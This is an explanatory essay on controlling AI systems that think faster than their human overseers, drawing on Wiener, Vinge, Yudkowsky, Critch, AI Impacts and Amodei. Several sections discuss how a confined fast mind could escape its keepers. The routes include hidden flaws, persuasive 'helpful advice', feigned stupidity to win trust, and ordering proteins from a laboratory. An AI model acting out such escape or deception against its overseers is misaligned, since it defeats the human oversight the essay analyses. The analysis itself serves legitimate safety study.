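# Can a slower mind control a faster one?

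## What it means to think faster, and what control requires

Control across a speed gap is a problem in the study of artificial intelligence and automatic machinery. One party tries to keep the actions of another, which thinks much faster, within limits set by the slower one, stopping the faster one if necessary. Usually the slower party is a group of people and the faster one is a computer system that reasons many times as fast as they do.

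*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) surveys research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. It takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom the idea of a machine that thinks up to a million times faster than a person, and infers that people would find such a machine very hard to control. That inference is not obvious, and other writers have argued for or against it using stories about aliens and about fast minds held by slower keepers (Vernor Vinge told the best-known one), cases from history and nature, control engineering, and experiments.

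In this report, the overseer is the slower party. Oversight is the part of control that consists of watching, understanding and judging what the other party does. An overseer can have only oversight or only the power to intervene. A spectator may understand a car crash perfectly but be unable to prevent it, and anyone can unplug a machine without understanding it.

### Speed, quality and numbers

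One mind can outdo another by running faster, by reasoning better and finding answers the other would miss however long it had, or by running as many copies that work in parallel. Arguments about control often treat these advantages as one, although they create different problems for an overseer.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) names three kinds of superintelligence, which are speed, quality and collective. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence* reports the definition of the first as a system that can do what a human mind can do, only much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, describes a quality superintelligence as one that can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, without necessarily being faster at other tasks. Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence* describes the collective kind as a system of many smaller intellects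 that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields.

Speed is the easiest of these to measure. The speed ratio, *k*, is the number of units of thinking time the faster mind gets for every unit the slower mind gets. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a software copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes the passage, in which an emulation at *k* = 10,000 writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one at *k* = 1,000,000 does a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. The example isolates speed because the emulation has the same quality of mind as the original person, with more time to think.

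The table shows how much thinking time the faster mind gets while the overseer does one thing.

| The overseer | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 10,000 | *k* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reacts in one second | 10 seconds | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| spends ten minutes on a review | 100 minutes | 17 hours | 69 days | 19 years |
| works an eight-hour day | 80 hours | 33 days | 9 years | 913 years |
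| waits a week for a committee | 70 days | 23 months | 192 years | 19,000 years |

These figures assume that the faster mind never pauses and that *k* holds for whole trains of thought. The large values of *k* in the literature tend to come from hardware. *Superintelligence 5* lists components that switch ten million times faster than neurons, but that figure doesn't measure how long it takes to have an idea. Finding *k* for a real system requires measuring the system's speed on whole tasks.

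The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes speed from intelligence by pointing out that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* reports a similar argument from Toby Walsh that a dog would never beat a decent human at chess, however much its thinking was sped up. But Hutter also finds the boundary hard to draw, because many algorithms return better answers the longer they run. Chess is the extreme case, since an exhaustive search to the end of every line would play perfectly given enough time. An overseer with a deadline who sees better decisions therefore cannot tell whether they came from more computation in the time available or from greater intelligence.

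A workable way to separate speed from quality of thought is to imagine that the slower mind has unlimited time. Any advantage the other mind still has is one of quality. This matters for control because, if the other mind is only faster, the slower one can eventually understand what it did from a good recording. Hutter argues that outsiders could replay a fast virtual world in slow motion and understand it if intelligence has an upper bound and people are not far below it, though he doubts they are that close. From inside such a world, the outsiders would look "slower (but not dumber)".

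Adding more people has a different effect from making one person faster. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel are only a little quicker than one. Anders Sandberg's paper on the consequences of ever faster computation, *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), shows how the gain from working in parallel depends on the task. Adding *N* numbers takes about *N* steps on one processor but only about log *N* steps on *N* processors, which add pairs, then pairs of the results, and so on. Calculating the paths of three bodies under gravity does not split up in this way, because each step needs the result of the one before.

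The ratio *k* measures serial speed, the rate at which a single line of thought advances, rather than throughput, the amount of work that many copies finish together. An overseer could keep up with a thousand copies at human speed by hiring enough people, but no amount of hiring would match one copy at a thousand times human speed on a task that can't be divided.

### Control as a loop

In a control loop, an overseer observes, understands, decides and acts, then observes the effect and begins again. The reaction delay is the time from a change in the system to when the overseer's response takes effect. A speed gap strains every step that contributes to this delay.

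An observer who reads the faster mind's reasoning at their own thinking pace needs *k* hours for every hour it runs. To keep up, they can read only one part in *k*, or one per cent at *k* = 100. Hutter expects outsiders to record and replay with a growing lag until the recording equipment falls behind, and then to monitor only coarse statistics.

If the two minds are equal in quality, understanding is no harder than before, but the situation has changed by the time the overseer understands it, so the overseer decides on old information. When there is no time to deliberate, people may still have time for what Sandberg calls "cached" actions, which are plans they made beforehand and can start quickly. Acting also takes time. Sandberg gives the example of an empire, which cannot hold a rebellious province if the province can raise an army before troops arrive from the capital. The old remedy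 was to give local governors the power to respond. Such a governor is a delegate, a fast party that restrains another fast party on behalf of a slow one.

The empire suggests a general condition, which a line of algebra makes plainer. Suppose that some irreversible harm needs *W* hours of thinking, at the overseer's pace, and *P* hours of waiting on the outside world for deliveries, construction or other people's replies. If these follow one another, the faster mind needs *W*/*k* + *P* hours. An overseer with reaction delay *D*, who notices at the start, is in time if

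*D* < *W*/*k* + *P*.

Let *W* be 1,000 hours and *P* two days. At *k* = 100, the overseer has 58 hours. At *k* = 1,000,000, the thinking takes only 3.6 seconds, but the overseer still has about 48 hours, only ten fewer than before. If the harm consists entirely of messages or trades, so that *P* is close to zero, the overseer has only about 3.6 seconds at the higher speed. An overseer who can see only the physical steps has at most *P* in either case.

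In Bostrom's best-known example, a mind at *k* = 10,000 could watch a friend's dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for several hours and order a replacement meanwhile. Several hours is an overestimate, since a cup falls a metre in about 0.45 seconds, which would feel like 75 minutes to such a mind. The shop would still deliver at its ordinary speed. Sandberg likewise argues that the world is sluggish to a fast controller because large moving parts respond slowly, and that early decisions are often based on little data.

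All this concerns stopping or correcting a system while it runs, but an overseer can also try to set its goals beforehand. The system's speed doesn't matter at that stage, so the designer can take ten years to choose the goals, whatever the value of *k*. However, a mistake in them may go uncorrected once the system is running.

### Wiener's argument

The argument about time scales goes back at least to Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) started from the speed of machines rather than from superior intelligence. He observed that machines already acted far faster than people over a limited range of tasks, so people might not understand what a machine had done until long after it had finished, when criticism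 would be useless. People can lose control simply because they are too slow, as when a driver's car hits a wall before he can react to seeing it.

Wiener then argued that control requires knowing when to brake as well as having a brake. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves, yet he cannot stand up because his muscles and tendons do not send signals about his position. Similarly, if a machine handles its data faster than we can, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy sets a broom to carrying water and cannot stop it. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

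Another of his examples is a bottle factory that runs at maximum output until its owner goes bankrupt, because he learns six months late that he should have stopped. The delay causes the bankruptcy, and nothing in the factory thinks quickly, so the example supports a claim about delay in general but provides little evidence about fast minds.

Wiener drew his best-known conclusion from the missing information. If a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that we lack the data to intervene before the action is complete, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He worried about a machine that learns from war games when to launch missiles. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a war that the country does not survive. He repeated the warning in *Machines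 Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview in U.S. News & World Report, where he asked for a criterion that is what you want and not a formalization of it.

His conclusion depends on the action being both fast and irrevocable. If a machine's proposals wait for approval, there is still time to correct them, however quickly the machine produced them. When the action is both fast and irrevocable, control depends on specifying the machine's aims correctly beforehand, which has never been easy, even for slow machines.

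In the last and most general step of his argument, which people seldom quote, Wiener held that trouble of this sort arises whenever two controllers on very different time scales act together, whichever is faster. In one of his examples, the person is the faster one. Science develops so slowly that fifty years of it are like a day in one life. An individual scientist, though faster, is not in charge of the process and can hardly judge whether it serves the ends he cares about. The article also describes a clever Greek slave who dominates a duller Roman master, but the slave's advantage is in quality of thought rather than speed.

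### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a checkers program that learned from experience, the kind of machine Wiener's article relied on. He published a rebuttal in *Science* that September. In the extract reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel answers that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He argues that, barring malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Its apparent intentions, he says, are either those its programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones it derives from these by the programmer's rules.

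Samuel's own research is a little at odds with this. In the abstract of his checkers paper, he reported that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of machine play, to beat the person who wrote its program. The computer started with the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but not their correct weights. It found weights using a procedure that Samuel had programmed.

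Modern neural networks take this much further. Their developers choose the data, the objective and the training procedure, and training then sets the enormous list of numbers that determines how the system behaves. Samuel's claim about origins still holds, since everything in such a system traces back to something people did. But his reassurance fails, because it relied on the programmer knowing the machine's intentions from having written them down, and training can produce a subsidiary aim without anyone knowing.

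Samuel had considered something like this case. According to *Will the computer outwit man?*, a *Fortune* article (Burck, 1964), he granted that a machine as complex as the brain might act independently of people, but he thought the chance of building one was about equal to that of every American having a heart attack on the same night. He also held that control over a mechanical brain would grow only as far as understanding of it grew, and Wiener could have agreed. They differed over whether people could build working machines before understanding them, as has since happened with trained networks.

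Wiener's point about speed applies whether or not a machine has a will. A car has no will, but it can hit a wall before its driver can stop it. Burck also reports a warning by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler that military computers would react too quickly for the people nominally making the judgments, which could happen without the machines rebelling.

Samuel attributed his machine's victories to memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in a few seconds an analysis that would take a man years. That is a speed ratio in the millions on one narrow task, yet the program was no danger to him, whether or not it had a will, because all it could do was make a move and wait for his. In comments on Wiener drafted two decades later, Samuel (1981) credited computers with a million-fold speed advantage over the brain and still called Wiener's fears an "almost paranoid obsession". His position is closer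 to Wiener's than his tone suggests, because speed doesn't give a machine a bad purpose but does leave people less time to notice one.

### Cybernetic gaps and the argument from speed

Sandberg calls Wiener's problem a cybernetic gap, meaning a gap in speed between computation and the control over it. Control fails directly when the overseer cannot track the system's state or decide how to respond fast enough. Only relative speed matters, so nothing changes if controller and process speed up together. Sandberg also describes an "ethical gap" between the pace of computation and the pace of the human world, which makes it hard to set the goals that fast systems pursue. The two gaps correspond to Wiener's two kinds of control, intervening while a system runs and choosing its purpose beforehand.

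Sandberg also notes that authorities can narrow a cybernetic gap, for instance by imposing delays on trading or installing automatic circuit-breakers that halt a market. A circuit-breaker stops events that somebody specified in advance but may let others through.

The fullest recent statement of the argument is AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024), by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart ("x-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). The argument has four steps. First, advancing AI may bring very rapid change in technology and society. Second, faster change leaves people less meaningful control, because making non-random choices takes time. Third, events could move so fast that human involvement is negligible. Fourth, a future that people have no continuing part in choosing is likely to be bad by human standards.

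AI Impacts acknowledges that "speed" can mean several things in this argument. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, new AI systems may arrive faster than comparable technologies did, AI may produce other inventions such as weapons faster, or society may change faster as a result. Only the first meaning involves a fast mind and a slow overseer, and AI Impacts classes it as a form of a different argument, about losing control to a superior party. The others could hold even if no single AI system thought faster than a person, provided there were enough systems.

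AI Impacts lists five counterarguments, and four of them are aimed at the broad version. It is unclear whether AI will speed up progress much more than other technologies, or whether deliberate steering has had much to do with civilisation's survival so far. Predicting an event as rare as the destruction of humanity requires strong evidence. The argument would also count against a wide range of technologies, with no sign that it picks out the dangerous ones. A reader could accept all four and still doubt that a person can supervise a mind at *k* = 1,000.

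The remaining objection does apply to that case. AI will probably speed up the detection of risks and the response to them, as well as the risks themselves. This shortens the overseer's reaction delay in the loop and so offsets a high *k*. But the delay is shorter because other fast systems take over observation, and perhaps decision, and the overseer then has to find out whether those systems can be trusted.

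## Thought experiments about a fast mind held by slow keepers

Later writers imagined a fast mind that wants to escape its keepers, unlike Wiener's machines, which did harm without wanting to escape. These writers usually asked readers to put themselves in the mind's place. The keepers rely on confinement, which means holding the mind in a restricted environment with limited outside contact.

### Vinge's locked house

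The best-known version comes from *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote for a NASA symposium. The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could safely use the results of superhuman machines by confining the machines or binding them with rules. Vinge replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being kept in their house, with only limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He had little doubt that the captive, over some years of the captive's own time, could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

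If the fast mind runs *k* = 1,000,000 times faster than its keepers, one year for it lasts 32 seconds for them, so five years of planning would take less than three minutes of their time.

Vinge leaves most of the reasoning to the reader. Spelled out, it needs these premises:

1. The prisoner reasons as well as an ordinary person and gets a million hours of thought for every hour its masters get.
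2. The prisoner wants to leave, and goes on wanting to for years.
3. The masters let the prisoner run all that time without finding out what it is planning.
4. The data link carries enough information for the prisoner to learn what would sway its masters and to send them advice.
5. Some advice exists that a mind of human quality could think of, that the masters would follow, and that would free the prisoner.
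6. Given years to look, the prisoner finds that advice.

If all six hold, the prisoner gets out. Speed makes the search more likely to succeed and gives the masters less time to notice it, but it can't create a flaw in the house or give the prisoner a reason to leave.

The assumption that a flaw exists is easier to defend than it looks, because the prisoner needs only one flaw that the masters missed. If a hundred masters spend ten years checking the house, they do a thousand years of thinking, which the prisoner can match in under nine hours of the masters' time.

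Vinge changed the wording in a magazine version later that year, *Technological Singularity* (1993), where the prisoner comes up with "a way to escape" instead of helpful advice. Advice frees the prisoner only if the masters read it, believe it and act on it, all at their own pace, and they can refuse at any point. But a prisoner who finds a technical way out may not need them at all. Masters who never act on anything the prisoner sends are safe from its advice, but they also gain nothing by keeping the prisoner. Drexler proposed examining the results first, so the dispute depends partly on whether slow people can check a fast mind's work.

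### The fast dog

Vinge called this kind of fast thinking "weak superhumanity". He thought strong superhumanity would take more than speeding up a human-quality mind, though he found it hard to say precisely what it would be. Bostrom later drew a similar distinction between speed and quality superintelligence.

To show the difference, Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. He plainly expected the answer to be no. He added that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind first, but then the rewiring would account for the insight.

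The dog example also limits what the locked-house example can prove. If getting out takes an idea that no human mind could have, a human prisoner stays inside at any value of *k*. Vinge's argument therefore covers only those locks that a person could beat with enough time. He meant it as a minimum case, in which even weak superhumanity would be too much for the keepers. Although he is the writer most often cited for the argument from speed, he didn't think speed was the most important thing about superhuman minds, and he thought the best guesses about the future would come from considering strong superhumanity.

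### Humanity as the prisoner

*That Alien Message* (2008), a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, makes the whole human species the captive fast mind. In the story, people have an average IQ of 140, and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein, rather than one in a million. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one star each second, by a factor of exactly 256 up or down. Scientists read the changes as binary digits. The flickering stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits, then starts again ten years later.

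The bits turn out to form a picture, laid out as a grid. To avoid theories that fit only the data they were built on, scientists show bright students just the first 32 rows and test how well the students' models predict the other 224. The third picture forces the scientists to substantially revise the physics they have inferred, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. Thousands of years later, people realise that tentacled creatures are trying to teach them the word for "rock", and that the human universe is probably a simulation on the creatures' computer. Humanity hides its intelligence, gradually wins the creatures' trust and escapes without their suspecting anything.

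Between the first message and the end, three days pass for the aliens and half a billion years for humanity. That makes *k* about 60 billion, so one alien second lasts about 1,900 human years. Humanity waits a million years for the aliens to explain how to send a reply, which is less than nine minutes of alien time.

Yudkowsky gave the prisoners many advantages besides speed. They are a whole civilisation, and while most people lie frozen, another hundred million are born into the small crew that runs the Earth. They also reason better than their keepers, whose Einsteins "may be our undergrads". The keepers are careless too, since they underestimate what they have made and never check. In the closing lines, Yudkowsky writes that the aliens "weren't very smart", even apart from their slowness.

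Removing these advantages one at a time suggests how much each contributes. Ordinary people might need ten thousand years to decode the pictures instead of a few decades, but that is only five seconds to the aliens, so high intelligence matters little at this stage. The number of people matters more, because one person would have to work alone for longer than any civilisation has lasted. The aliens' carelessness matters most, because if they had halted the simulation as soon as anyone in it began studying them, they would have lost nothing, whatever the value of *k*.

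People still use the story to introduce AI risk. Arthur Frost adapted it for a video, *That Alien Message The Animation* (2024), and Yudkowsky reviewed the script.

### People who look like plants

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch found that whenever he told a story of this kind, describing one way that AI might destroy humanity, his listeners thought of a way to prevent that one and stopped worrying. In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, Critch (2022) recommends starting from speed instead. Transistors can fire about 10 million times faster than brain cells, he says, so people might seem like plants or rocks to digital minds. He then plays a slow-motion film in which people near a railway track barely move, and asks the listener to imagine a year of human history as 10 million years for the machines.

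Critch had tried the argument on around 30 people and shown the film to about half of them. He reported that all of them seemed more thoughtful once he compared people to plants, and that those who saw the film spent much more time thinking up their own ideas of what could go wrong. The trial was informal, and Critch both made the case and judged the response, so it is weak evidence that the film persuades people. As one commenter pointed out, it is no evidence that their views become more accurate. Critch granted that speed is neither necessary nor sufficient for danger.

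Another commenter explained the figure of 10 million as a processor's billion cycles a second divided by a neuron's hundred firings a second. Like other ratios taken from hardware, it doesn't measure how long a whole thought takes. An early commenter replying to Critch noted that modern hardware struggles to run even good image-recognition models at 60 frames a second, and suggested that a ratio of 100 was far more plausible. Someone else expected the hardware of advanced AI to become more like the brain, which would shrink the advantage in serial speed. The film may also be slowed down less than advertised, since a commenter who looked up the camera's frame rate got a slowdown of 26 rather than 100.

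The person who proposed *k* = 100 thought the argument mostly still worked. It does, but the lower ratio makes it a different argument. If a keeper needs ten seconds to reach a switch, a mind at *k* = 10,000,000 has three years to prepare, while a mind at *k* = 100 has 17 minutes. One participant compared the lower ratio to a war in which one side gets only four days a year. That side has a terrible handicap, but it can still act by holding meetings, issuing orders and posting guards.

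The comparison with plants also involves differences other than speed. People can do as they like with trees mainly because trees don't think, and a tree that grew a million times faster still wouldn't plan anything. Standing still doesn't make something powerless either, since a prison wall can hold prisoners who can run.

### Running unwatched and wanting out

Vinge's masters and Yudkowsky's aliens both leave the fast mind running. Yet anyone who runs a mind on their own computer can also control its clock. Suppose the keepers run it for *r* seconds, then stop it for *R* seconds while they inspect it. The ratio they face is no longer *k* but

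*k* × *r* / (*r* + *R*).

If Vinge's masters ran their prisoner for 32 seconds at a time and spent a week on inspection after each run, it would live about one year per week, and its speed advantage would fall from a millionfold to about 52-fold. The aliens would need an automatic timer, because they would have to stop their simulation after half a millisecond to limit humanity to a year.

Keepers who pause the mind give up most of the speed that made it useful, and they still have to get through a year of thought in a week. They would also have to inspect the thinking itself. The people in Yudkowsky's story pretend to be stupid, so aliens who read only their messages would find nothing wrong. Pausing doesn't help in Critch's scenario, where fast machines run all over the world under many owners and no single keeper can pause them all.

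Readers can easily miss the assumption that the prisoner wants to leave. Vinge asks them to imagine themselves locked in, so they naturally give the prisoner their own dislike of captivity. Yudkowsky's humans have a further motive, because powerful but stupid creatures could end their world by accident. A machine might acquire a similar aim, but that would depend on how people built and trained it, not on how fast it thinks.

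The wish also has to last for half a billion years, about a hundred thousand times as long as recorded history, and in all that time nobody in the story tips off the aliens or abandons the plan. Vinge guessed that his fast thinker would "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks at his ratio is 57,000 years. A commenter on *That Alien Message* predicted that an uploaded Einstein who saw one picture every ten years would go mad and die. Yudkowsky's humans stay sane, the commenter argued, because they have a whole world of their own to live in and learn from.

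### How much gets through the link

Vinge said that the prisoner would have limited data access, but not how limited. If the link carries *B* bits per second of the keepers' time, a prisoner that thinks *k* times faster receives *B*/*k* bits per second of its own time, and has *k*/*B* seconds to think about each bit. With *k* at a million and an old-fashioned line of 1,000 bits a second, the prisoner receives a bit every 17 minutes, or about eleven letters a day. A book of 600,000 letters, which the keepers could send in 80 minutes, would take about 150 years of the prisoner's time to arrive.

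By any given moment on the keepers' clock, the prisoner has received the same number of bits however fast it thinks. A faster prisoner can think more about each bit, but this helps only as long as it can still learn more from the same data.

Yudkowsky's aliens sent far more data than Vinge's masters needed to. They sent the humans a picture of four million bits every ten human years, which is about five thousandths of a second for the aliens. At the aliens' speed, that is a video feed of some 190 frames and 800 million bits a second.

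### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky wrote the story mainly to argue that people extract very little from the evidence they have. He claimed that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might guess the theory from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

Yudkowsky supported this claim by noting that the laws of physics are not very complicated, and that the mathematician Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry Einstein used before any physicist needed it. He accepted that evidence has limits, since one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. But thirty perfectly informative bits would be enough to single out one hypothesis among a billion equally likely ones, and each picture in his story has more than four million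 bits.

In 2023 titotal, a blogger with a doctorate in computational physics, examined the apple claim in detail and agreed with part of it. Two frames in which the apple turns slightly could reveal that it is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third could show that its speed is changing. After that, each new frame adds less information, and frame 2,001 adds almost none.

But the frames contain almost no information about what causes the fall. In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, but two apples dropped side by side don't visibly approach each other. Apples of 100 grams, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each one roughly a nanometre in ten seconds. (The post gives a tenth of that distance because it doesn't divide by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. To explain the fall by attraction,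 the observer has to suppose that something out of view is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. It would be simpler to suppose that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but this took a deliberate experiment with a very heavy ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts. The post also invites readers to study pictures of an apple and some grass for clues to general relativity, then reveals that both are computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither Einstein's nor Newton's theories of gravity.

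Yudkowsky and titotal are arguing about slightly different claims. Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be on the superintelligence's list of hypotheses, and allowed that Newton's theory might rank above it. As titotal reads the passage, the superintelligence has to give general relativity a fairly high probability, because a theory on a list is of no use until evidence favours it. Titotal's standard is the right one for a prisoner, because a mind planning an escape might list a thousand theories about its keepers but may give itself away if it acts on a wrong one.

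Yudkowsky has since given experiments more weight. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares accept that minds thinking a thousand times faster than people wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, since they would sometimes have to wait for results. They argue that the limit is weaker than it seems, because a fast thinker can look for the answer in old observations, replace a slow test with several quick and rough ones, or design a device that will work whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

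Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is again Einstein. Astronomers tested general relativity on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919, but the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's could not. Yudkowsky and Soares say careful thinkers could tell that it was correct without waiting for the eclipse. The example is a good one, but it also supports titotal, who points out that astronomers had needed centuries of extremely precise telescope observations to detect the oddity. Einstein didn't need a new experiment because slower people had already collected the data.

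An AI system that has learned from a large share of everything people have written may be in the same position. It has the Mercury observations before its keepers open any link, and it also knows a great deal about the keepers. On this point titotal agrees, saying that no real system would be nearly as short of data as the one watching the apple. The apple example therefore shows that what the keepers choose to teach a mind beforehand can matter more than how narrow they make the link afterwards, but it doesn't show that a confined AI would be helpless.

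### Two makers and their creatures

Science fiction has also told the story from the keepers' side. In Theodore Sturgeon's "Microcosmic God" (1941), a reclusive biochemist named Kidder breeds tiny intelligent creatures that live and reproduce so fast that their civilisation advances by centuries while he watches. He threatens them with changes to their environment, waits for them to invent a remedy, and passes off the inventions as his own. He poses as their god and kills many of them when they disobey. He couldn't keep up with their thinking, but he stays in charge because he controls the conditions they live in. The trouble comes from a greedy banker. At the end, the creatures have built an impenetrable shield over Kidder's island, and the narrator wonders uneasily what will happen if they ever come out.

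In Greg Egan's *Crystal Nights* (2008), the technology billionaire Daniel Cliff simulates the evolution of intelligent beings inside a crystal. Julie Dehghani, an AI researcher he tries to hire, turns him down because the beings would suffer and die in the process. Cliff answers that somebody worse might do it first, and goes ahead. He does not stay in charge of his creatures, who "find a third way and forge their own destiny", according to one of the reviews in Vector's *BSFA nominee*.

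Both makers are slower than their creatures and have complete power over the world the creatures live in. Sturgeon's maker keeps control for many generations and Egan's does not, so the speed gap alone doesn't determine how such a story ends. The endings differ because Sturgeon and Egan made different choices about what the creatures could do, what they wanted, and what their makers would overlook.

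A story can still be useful. Kidder is at least a coherent fictional counterexample to the claim that no slow keeper could ever control a fast mind, and his method can be examined for hidden mistakes. Yudkowsky's humans give a reader who thinks a locked box is obviously safe a specific way for it to fail. But a story can't show how likely either outcome is. Each added detail makes a plot more vivid but, strictly speaking, less probable, since more things have to go as described. Authors also choose plots that people will want to read. A story about a prisoner who stays quietly in the house would be hard to sell, so published escapes are a poor guide to how often keepers would fail.

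## Comparing AI to the arrival of a superior civilisation

In the stories about Vinge's prisoner and Yudkowsky's aliens, the slow keepers already hold the fast mind at the start. Other writers compare AI to a superior civilisation that has yet to arrive. Some want people to prepare while there is time, and their argument depends little on how fast the newcomers think. Others argue that people could not control the newcomers once they arrived, and speed might matter a great deal to that argument.

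### Warnings before the arrival

In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked readers of The Independent to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had sent a message saying it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that people would probably not reply "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on", yet the world was treating AI in more or less that way. They complained that little serious research went on outside a few small non-profit institutes, and they wanted more. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group whose work they cited, quoted this complaint.

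Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) has a shorter version of the comparison, which Will Henshall retells in a profile for TIME. Aliens email humanity to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. Russell himself was in no great hurry. In his review *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Russell's timeline of about eighty years and describes him as asking only for a few people to look into the problem. After more than 30,000 people signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, Russell told Henshall that humanity had "returned to the office".

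People should begin preparing if a superior party may well be coming, its arrival would matter enormously, and useful work can begin now. The case for preparing would be just as good if the aliens thought at exactly human speed (*k* = 1). Preparation does have to fit within the warning time, and the latest warning is much shorter than the one Russell's aliens give. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave humanity only "a couple of years to adapt", as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate would be ready before Russell's aliens arrived, but it would come far too late on Hinton's timeline.

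The comparison also makes the arrival look more certain than it is. In an interview published as *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton warns that We're Creating 'Alien Beings'*, Hinton argues that people should be as concerned as if they had spotted an alien invasion fleet through a telescope. Anyone with a telescope could confirm that the fleet was there, but experts on AI disagree about what is coming. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity "not grounded on science", according to Constantin. Hinton himself says in the same interview that the number means nobody has a clue. In his reply to Huang, he said that you wouldn't get on a bus if somebody told you it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. This comparison is less memorable, but it makes a better case for preparing because it includes the uncertainty.

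### Control after the arrival

Yudkowsky declined to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. In an article for TIME that March, he told readers to visualise a hostile superhuman AI as "an entire alien civilization, thinking at millions of times human speeds". This civilisation is at first confined to computers, and the creatures around it seem to it very stupid and very slow. The comparison reverses the roles in *That Alien Message*, where people are the faster thinkers.

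His image combines speed with quality of thought and with numbers, without showing how much each contributes. His other comparisons in the same article are a ten-year-old playing chess against the program Stockfish, the 11th century fighting the 21st, and Australopithecus fighting Homo sapiens. Speed helps Stockfish, but people in the 11th century thought as fast as people do now and would lose because they had no aircraft or machine guns. Australopithecus would lose because of its smaller brain. A reader can therefore find these examples convincing without learning anything about *k*.

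Yudkowsky also describes how an AI could get out of its computers by emailing DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, then using the proteins to build artificial life. However fast the AI thinks, it has to wait for the laboratory, and its overseers can cancel the order in the meantime. They will cancel it only if they can tell what the proteins are for, and hiding that depends more on how well the AI thinks than on how fast.

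Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. It opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an international panel asks an astronomer what one question she would ask the aliens. She would ask how they survived their technological adolescence without destroying themselves. The aliens in this scene have been through the same danger and might have advice, so they are not cast as invaders or prisoners.

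Later in the essay, Amodei compares AI to a country of geniuses. He asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser to a major state when 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. He thought such AI might be only one or two years away (Fortune, 2026), but allowed that it could take considerably longer. He calls the analogy imperfect because the geniuses could be anything from completely obedient to strange and alien in their motives.

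The essay gives more than one figure for the country's speed. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In the passage about the security adviser, he writes that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", but the same sentence ends with the country taking ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. While an overseer spends ten minutes on a review, the country gets 50 hours of thinking time at *k* = 300, compared with 100 minutes at *k* = 10.

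Waiting might explain part of the gap, since Amodei notes that the physical world or slower software may slow an AI system down. Suppose a person spends a tenth of a job waiting for such things. A system that thinks 300 times as fast but waits just as long would finish the job a little under ten times as fast. This is only a guess at his meaning, because he wrote about cognitive actions, which need not involve such waiting.

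The size of the country matters at least as much as its speed. At *k* = 10, the 50 million geniuses do as much thinking as 500 million people would, and at *k* = 100 as much as five billion, if they can divide the work. Even at *k* = 1, the country would worry a security adviser. Amodei lists five dangers: the country's own intentions, its use by terrorists, its use by a dictator, the damage to other economies, and the instability that very rapid change might cause. Only the last is mainly about pace, and much of that change would come from the country's numbers and ability.

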